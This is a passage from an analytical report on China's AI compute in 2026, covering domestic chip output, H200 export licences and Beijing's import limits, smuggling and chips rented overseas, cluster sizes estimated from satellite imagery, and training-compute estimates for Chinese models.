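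Either Huawei's share is below 80% or Cambricon is making fewer or slower chips than that. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives the second explanation some support, reporting that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chips became harder to get. Each Cambricon 690 also needs twice as much HBM as Huawei's smaller 950DT, so while both companies depend on the same memory makers, Cambricon's growth partly limits Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

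Smaller companies are also finding customers. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips in 2026, and gave up some chips it had meant to use itself. Alibaba and Baidu design their own chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects chips designed by Chinese internet companies to make up 23% of China's AI server market in 2026. TrendForce expects Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers to have 56%, up from 46% in 2025, and foreign companies to have 21%, down from 34%.

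## How many foreign chips Chinese developers can get

If Epoch AI's figures for Huawei are right, all Chinese companies will make chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. Developers who want more can import foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, use Huawei chips whose processors a foreign factory made for a front company, or rent chips in other countries. Legal imports looked the most promising at the start of 2026, when the US government began to license exports of Nvidia's H200. But by November, the Chinese government had let in only a small share of the chips approved for export.

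### From the ban of 2022 to case-by-case licences

The United States imposed its first general restrictions on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling a chip with slower links, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed, which put the H800 under the ban too. The main test became a chip's total processing performance:

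total processing performance = peak speed (trillion operations per second) × bits per number

A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 148 × 16, or about 2,400. The formula doesn't count memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 very fast memory and still sell it in China.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Beijing also had objections by then. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about suspected security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

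That December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and more memory than either. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application separately. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers have to show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

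The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan, before they go on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned.

### Few of the licensed chips arrived

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. Both figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which released the normally secret licence records on 19 November. If all the approved chips were H200s, their total rated computing power would match that of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

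EconoTimes reports that BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 43,000 for Baidu. It also approved 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, for the ride-hailing company DiDi and for the video company Kuaishou. But the tables, dated 11 May, list these transactions as "Approved, not shipped".

Two months later, on 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the number of H200s and similar chips shipped was still "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

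The first notable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. The May tables listed 75,000, so BIS may have raised the allowance since then. Chinese regulators told the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and allowed them to ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

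Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has to approve every purchase. Tom's Hardware also doubts that Hong Kong has enough electricity to run the chips. Each chip needs up to two kilowatts of site capacity, so half a million would need up to about a gigawatt.

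About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Beijing had still not approved any large shipment.

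Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on these numbers. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s had cost about 2 million yuan, which is about $37,000 per chip. At that price $2.4 billion would buy 65,000 chips, and at $25,000 it would buy 96,000. Either number is plausible if several companies got 10,000 each and some chips stayed in Hong Kong.

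The revenue is much harder to reconcile with 600,000 chips in storage, which would be worth $15 billion even at the lower price. Either Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips, or it recorded the sales elsewhere, or the 600,000 figure is too high. The first explanation has some support, since Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia itself was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

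| | Chips | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million | May 2026 | Licence records |
| Licensed, Nvidia and AMD | 879,000 | May 2026 | Licence records |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | November 2026 | Two unnamed people |
| H200s sold | 65,000 to 96,000 | August to October 2026 | Calculated from revenue |
| H200s received by each of several large companies | 10,000 | November 2026 | One unnamed person |

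Kress also said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Beijing's reasons

For at least part of the period from August to November, Beijing's approval was therefore the binding constraint on H200 imports to the mainland. Chinese permission could have brought in several hundred thousand chips without more American licences. But companies wanted the H200 so badly because American policy kept them from buying Blackwell chips, and BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. The two governments' effects are harder to separate earlier in the year, because BIS was still issuing the licences.

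Reuters attributes Beijing's policy to concern about dependence on American technology, and the Financial Times attributes it to a wish to help Chinese chipmakers grow. Officials seem to have tried to limit the harm to AI developers. In July they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information cited by AsiaOne. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which suits Huawei's chips better than training does.

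The policy cannot have raised Huawei's sales much in 2026, since Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand anyway. The benefit to Huawei would come later, because a company that cannot count on Nvidia has a reason to order from Huawei in advance and to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Meanwhile, the policy deprives Chinese developers of a lot of computing power. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the rated computing power of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

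McGuire's view that Beijing limits imports as a negotiating tactic also fits what happened. Chips stored in Hong Kong could cross the border quickly if Beijing got what it wanted from Washington, or if Chinese factories fell short of its expectations.

### Graphics cards that need no special permission

Chinese companies also tried to buy weaker Nvidia products that comply with American rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, so it is a poor substitute for an H200 in a large training cluster. But a company could use it for smaller jobs and free up better chips for training.

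The limit here is Nvidia's production. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, which would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million cards worldwide in 2027, while orders from China alone had passed six million.

The three companies offered more than $35 billion for second-rate hardware, almost twice what Alibaba had planned to spend on AI in a year. In the dispute between McGuire and Chan about why Chinese companies spend so little on AI, this supports McGuire's view that a shortage of chips limits them more than a shortage of money. But customers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have a reason to order far more than they want, so the real demand is probably much smaller.

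### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the hardest route to measure, because everyone involved has a reason to hide it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's total, excluding chips that Chinese companies use remotely, is at most about 1.9 million H100e. A third of that would be around 600,000 H100e, built up over several years. Both estimates are uncertain, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

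Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules.

Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still looking into it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. The testimony makes it harder to doubt that smuggling exists, but it does not help to estimate how many chips are smuggled.

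Prices suggest that unofficial sellers can still find H200 and Blackwell chips, but not as many as Chinese buyers want. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $111,000 per chip, three times what Huawei was quoting for an Ascend 950DT, which has half the H200's rated speed. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. The price increase does not show whether smuggling has grown or shrunk, because demand for computing power rose over the same year.

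High prices also make it harder to build a frontier cluster from smuggled chips. At $111,000 per chip, 100,000 H200s would cost about $11 billion, and the buyer would have to gather 12,500 servers from scattered sellers without Nvidia's support.

The line between legal and illegal sales is not always clear. The House committee says that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on companies that might be fronts for smuggling. A loophole may also have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China obtain Blackwell chips. BIS issued guidance on it on 31 May 2026, but Republican congressman Bill Huizenga complained that the guidance let the companies keep chips they already had. Kessler replied that any company without a licence should report its own violation, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

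Enforcement had also slowed by then. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Sources told Reuters that the department had held back more than 100 names, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

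### Processors made abroad for Huawei

Huawei has also obtained processors from Taiwan. American rules have kept it from ordering its own designs from TSMC since 2020, so other companies placed the orders and hid where the dies were going. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies this way, which would make this one of the largest breaches of the export controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about a fifth of packages fail, so 2.9 million dies would make about 1.2 million chips, or roughly 900,000 H100e. Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the quarter to October come to about a tenth of that.

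Estimates of Huawei's output since 2024 already include these processors, so adding them would count them twice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department told foreign factories to presume that advanced processors above a certain size were restricted unless an approved company had designed or packaged them. New front companies may still get past such checks.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still rent them. American export controls apply to the sale and shipment of chips. If a foreign company owns a chip and keeps it in a country such as Malaysia, a customer in China can generally use it over the internet without breaking the rules. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

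Renting may add more computing power than any other foreign source. ChinaTalk's figures, based mostly on data through 2025, imply that Chinese companies were using roughly a million H100e remotely. SemiAnalysis has identified ByteDance as the largest customer of Oracle, an American cloud company. According to one projection, their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the summer of 2026. The B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so the cluster would hold about 625,000 H100e. That would give one company access to about as much computing power as all the H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong.

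Rented chips have another advantage over smuggled ones, since the owner can install thousands of them together, with Nvidia's help. But Washington or the owner can end the arrangement. Rented chips also don't use China's abundant electricity, because they draw power from the grid of the country they are in. If Chinese developers do more of their training in Malaysia or Thailand, the power available in Inner Mongolia matters less.

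Members of both parties in Congress want to stop this. At the December hearing the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips remotely, and called it unacceptable, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Two bills address the problem in different ways:

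- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips in the same way as exports. The House has passed it, as International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported on 12 November. It will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, is weaker. According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily.

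If the first bill becomes law, the Commerce Department will still have to write the rules that decide which customers and chips need a licence. The administration has been preparing its own rule, as The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said that officials might show a draft to the industry as early as September. It called the rule a cut-down version of the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to control AI chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025. Kessler told Congress in July that he did not want to replace the diffusion rule, though he promised further action on chips and AI.

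In the short run, the threat of a US ban may have led Chinese companies to rent more computing power overseas. By November, according to International Business Times, they were rushing to secure Nvidia computing power there before the United States could block their access.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

In early 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast how much computing power China would acquire that year. His median was 320,000 B300-equivalents (about 800,000 H100e), with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000 (about 375,000 to 1.5 million H100e). He left out rented chips because the Chinese customers do not own them.

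Grunewald expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through front companies. His medians for the separate sources do not add up to his median for the total, which can happen when a forecast allows for a small chance of a very large number. Suppose two independent sources each have a two-thirds chance of supplying 10,000 chips and a one-third chance of supplying 100,000. Each source's median is 10,000, but there is a 56% chance that at least one supplies 100,000, so the median total is 110,000. The amounts below are therefore calculated by multiplying the total by his rough percentages, and are not his own medians.

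| Source | Share of forecast | Forecast (H100e) | Newest figure (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 60% | 480,000 | 65,000 to 96,000, sold from August to October |
| Huawei chips | 25%, made in China only | 200,000 | 880,000, Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2026 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad | 15% | 120,000 | No comparable figure |
| Total | 100% | 800,000 | At least 950,000 |

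The H200 forecast was reasonable as a guess about American policy. Washington licensed more than the 480,000 chips the forecast implies, and Nvidia seems to have built more than that for China. But deliveries were probably a fifth of the forecast or less, mostly because of Beijing.

The total may still be close to the forecast, and well inside its range, because Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is more than four times as high as Grunewald's. The two estimates differ partly in what they count, since Epoch AI includes chips with processors from TSMC. Grunewald also expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei, but Huawei appears to have avoided this by giving half its chips slower memory. Without the chips with slower memory, Huawei's figure falls to about 500,000 H100e and the total to between 565,000 and 600,000, excluding any smuggled chips.

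For training, the mix of chips matters as much as their total computing power. An H200 has fast memory and runs the software that Chinese developers already use, while many of the Huawei chips that replaced H200s in the total have neither advantage. Chinese developers may therefore have acquired about as much rated computing power in 2026 as Grunewald expected but have less they can use for a large training run, unless they rent the difference abroad.

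## How large Chinese clusters and training runs are

Chinese companies rarely publish how many chips a training run used or how long it took, so outsiders estimate the size of clusters from satellite images and the compute used in training from what developers disclose about their models. The largest Chinese sites with published estimates hold roughly 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), less than a tenth as many as the largest American site. The largest training run in the estimates below, for Kimi K3, used a little over 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the 10^26 typical at the frontier.

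### Measuring Horinger by its cooling equipment

The best-documented site is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much power its computers could draw. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling units have to be able to remove about as much heat as the chips produce. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of units and calculated how much heat they could remove.

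The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, and AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers. The other two zones have four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghost images surround the tower fans, which means the fans were turning. Three buildings were running by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

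Because satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the buildings, Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start running four months after Huawei sells them. They estimate that the first building has mostly Ascend 910Cs with some older 910Bs, and that the others have only 910Cs. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to 216, including 170 for the three in operation.

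Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. That share is plausible for Huawei's flagship site, but this is a weak check because they used the same sales estimates to decide which chips to assume were there.

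Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and will stay far behind it until at least 2028. Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the figure to 5.5%. Horinger grew quickly in 2026, from 19,000 H100e at the start of May to 81,000 in August. But Epoch AI expects no more capacity after the fourth building until early 2028, when a fifth would bring the site to 141,000 H100e.

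### More chips, less computing power

Horinger is probably not the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus in another part of Inner Mongolia has held 123,000 H100e since December 2025 and will hold 388,000 by September 2027. Its operator, the data-centre company VNET, says the campus is meant for large language models and handles training. ByteDance may own and use the chips, but Epoch AI calls this speculative. Cottier and Bye think a second Huawei site, at Wuhu in eastern China, matches or slightly exceeds Horinger.

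Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has more chips than Horinger or the VNET campus but much less computing power. Epoch AI's data, as republished by Globaia (2026), list 213,211 of Nvidia's H20 chips there. An H20 can do 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so:

213,211 × (296 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 213,211 × 0.15 ≈ 32,000 H100e

Zhangbei has almost twice as many chips as Horinger but only two-fifths of the computing power. Both sites have about 170 megawatts of computing equipment, so Zhangbei needs 5.3 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent (H100e) and Horinger needs 2.1. The fast memory of Zhangbei's H20 chips makes the site better suited to serving users than to a large training run.

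Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) is based on less evidence than the Horinger estimate, with two high-resolution images instead of seven. In the newer image, from December 2025, some of the chillers appear to have snow in their fan openings, a sign that they were off. Epoch AI assumed that this half of the site would start in January. It also inferred that the chips are H20s. If Epoch AI is right, Zhangbei has about one in seven of all the H20s that Chinese companies bought.

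Chip counts from companies and the press are even harder to interpret, because they often leave out the type of chip. Li describes the Sugon 8000, a system in Zhengzhou, as China's first entirely homegrown cluster of 100,000 processors. It had been running for more than a month when a Global Times reporter visited in late August 2026. Li does not name the processor or give its speed. If each processor matched the average chip that ChinaTalk attributes to the Chinese designer Hygon, the system would have about 17,000 H100e. If each matched a 910C, it would have 76,000.

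Li gives a performance figure only for inference. The system could reportedly meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for AI tokens if it ran only inference. The hall covers only about 2,000 square metres because the processors sit in a liquid that boils and carries away their heat. Its small size makes it harder to find from above than a campus like Horinger.

The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, again without naming them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, inferred the likely type from Meituan's statement that each chip had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and points to the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. At about a third of an H100e each, 50,000 such chips equal only about 17,000 H100e.

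DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July 2026.

| Site or cluster | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | About 160,000 Ascend 910Cs | 123,000 | Satellite images, chip type inferred |
| Huawei, Horinger | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs | 81,000 | Satellite images, chip type inferred |
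| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 213,000 Nvidia H20s | 32,000 | Satellite images, chip type inferred |
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | 100,000 of unknown type | 17,000 to 76,000 | State media, speed assumed |
| Meituan | 50,000, probably Ascend 910Bs | 17,000 | Company statement, chip type inferred |
| DeepSeek's Huawei chips | 16,000 | About 10,000 | Leaked transcript |

### What a site like Horinger could train

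If Huawei used all of Horinger for one run, it could train a much larger model than any Chinese developer is known to have trained. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation for Huawei chips, the rate Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 of them. At that rate, 81,000 H100e would perform 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Cunningham also assumes that failures and restarts leave only 40 to 75% of the time for useful work, which reduces the total to between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is three to six times the estimated training compute of Kimi K3.

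Such a run is unlikely for now, for three reasons. Most of the capacity is new, so a 90-day run that started when the third building opened in August would have ended in November. Huawei also appears to share the campus among many customers. Finally, the estimate covers a whole site, which may contain several separate clusters. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

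Developers may also prefer foreign chips for large training runs. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training stage of large models. Z.ai trained GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the company's largest. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

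LongCat 2.0 is an important exception. Cunningham estimates that its run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier point in training, which suggests that at least one Chinese company can manage the failures common on a large domestic cluster. Meituan has not said how long the run took or how much time it lost to faults. In independent tests, LongCat scores about the same as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

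### The compute behind Chinese models

Chinese developers often publish enough about their open-weight models for others to calculate the size of a run. LongCat uses 48 billion parameters per token on average, and Meituan trained it on at least 35 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter and token:

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The table uses the same formula to calculate totals for other models, so none of these is a measurement. "Disclosed" means the developer published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and "estimated" means someone else had to assume one of them.

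| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters used per token | Tokens | FLOP | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Disclosed |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Disclosed |
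| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Disclosed |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | Disclosed |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 49 billion | About 33 trillion | Nearly 10^25 | Disclosed |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
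| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion, assumed | 2.2 × 10^25 | Estimated |
| Doubao | ByteDance | | | | Not disclosed | |

The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. The totals also cover only the main stage of training, so they exclude reinforcement learning, for which developers seldom publish figures.

The compute estimate for Kimi K3 is the most important number in the table and the least certain, because Moonshot has not said how much data it used. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat, and got 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the formula gives. The run would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 with 50 trillion. Even the highest of these estimates is less than a tenth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released a year earlier.

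ByteDance is the largest gap in the table because it buys and rents more chips than most of its Chinese competitors. Park's *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* mentions an unconfirmed ByteDance training run for a model with 10 trillion parameters. The model would have more than three times as many parameters as K3, but the size of the run would depend on how many parameters the model uses for each token.

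### How fast Chinese runs have grown

Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from other countries. It fitted trend lines to 49 Chinese language models and 60 from other countries, each of which was among the ten largest training runs of any kind in its group at the time.

The growth rates depend on how Epoch AI fitted the lines. Using only the largest model at each point, it found 3.1-fold growth in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. Another fit for China gave 3.5-fold growth. China's growth was slower in every fit, but the size of the gap varied widely.

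The data are also almost two years old. Epoch AI used its database as of 7 January 2025, when DeepSeek had not yet released R1 and only the first two models in the table were out. It inferred the compute from benchmark scores for 11 models whose developers had published too little information, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Newer models neither confirm nor refute the trend, because the growth rate depends on which model the comparison starts from. Training compute grew six- or sevenfold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, or about 3.1- to 3.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figures. Starting from Qwen2.5-72B gives only 1.8-fold a year, because that model used more than twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model, and the later switch to mixture of experts let Chinese developers build much larger models without larger training runs. For a time, the growth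 in compute therefore understated their progress.

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models would need about two years to reach the compute that other countries' models were using in January 2025. Two years of growth at 2.9 times a year implies an 8.4-fold gap then. If both trends held, the gap would grow to about 23-fold by January 2027, or 12-fold with the faster Chinese trend. Grok 4 took about 20 times as much compute as the estimate for K3, so the 23-fold projection looks closer to what has happened, although comparing two models is weak evidence.

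### How little of the budget goes into final runs

Chinese developers could make their largest runs several times bigger without buying more chips, because final runs use only a small part of their research compute. The shares that Denain and Wu estimated come to small sums at the two Chinese companies:

| | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
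| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed only their total spending on research compute, so Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each model the companies released. They converted this into dollars by assuming a utilisation rate and a rental price per chip. They matched the models to spending from one quarter earlier, since a company pays for training before it releases a model. For MiniMax without its video models, the share of spending that went to training released models could be anywhere from 6 to 24%. The Z.ai figure leaves out hardware the company owns, though it seems to rent most of what it uses.

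By the same method, at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation on H800s, Z.ai's $27 million could have bought about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, spread over all the models it released in a year. The entire $216 million could have bought nearly 10^26 FLOP, as much as a typical frontier training run uses.

Z.ai's budget was enough to rent about 12,000 chips for a full year. Spending it all on a single 90-day training run would have required 50,000 chips at once and left no money for the experiments Z.ai used to decide which model to build. American developers can spend much more on both training runs and experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

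These budgets give reason to doubt how much computing power is in a data centre reported more recently. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Bloomberg source who said that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's cost per gigawatt, filling the site would cost about $38 billion, roughly 175 times what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025. It would also take about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Either most of the building is empty or someone else is paying for the chips. The same source said that Z.ai had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which fits its budget much better.

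### Why so much remains unknown

Secrecy is the most obvious reason that the size of Chinese clusters and training runs is hard to establish. American export controls give developers a motive to hide Nvidia chips they should not have, and most developers are private companies that do not have to publish accounts. Even unusually detailed disclosures leave out important facts. DeepSeek's leaked transcript gives a figure for Huawei chips but does not show whether DeepSeek used them for the main training of V4. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 would be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later training, so the figure does not settle whether they were also used for the main training.

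Rented chips are also hard to attribute, because a data centre's location does not show who uses it. ByteDance's planned cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia could be several times the size of Horinger, but a count of sites in China would miss it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data that far. One of its readers objected that this delay should not prevent training. This is convincing for a run at a single site, where the chips exchange results mainly with one another and the developer in China only has to send instructions and data. Delays matter much more when a developer divides one run among distant sites.

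The chips inside China are spread across many sites. Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Its data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts. The VNET campus probably used about a fifth of that, and the rest went to other sites, some of which do no AI work.

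State-backed sites can be very small by comparison. TrendForce describes a data centre of state-owned China Unicom where Alibaba's cloud business filled the largest order, with 16,384 of its own chips. Those chips are together rated at 1,945 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 2,000 H100e if that figure is for 16-bit numbers. A developer could not easily combine such sites for one training run, even with a fast connection, because different Chinese chips use different software, number formats and networks. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on chips from several makers.

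Chinese sites are also harder for researchers to find. Epoch AI looks for sites in company announcements, news, social media, other databases and its own earlier research. It also uses satellite images, but it is still more likely to overlook a site that nobody has written about. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists more than 500 systems worldwide, also relies on public data. Epoch AI says its coverage of Chinese models may be worse because its staff have more trouble finding documents in Chinese, but it thinks they miss few of the largest models.

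Many of the chips Huawei has sold remain unaccounted for. Horinger and the VNET campus together would hold about 270,000 Ascend 910Cs, less than a third of the number Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The Wuhu site may have some of the others. If another developer has put 200,000 of them in one place, its cluster is larger than any in the estimates above.

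## Whether electricity limits American developers

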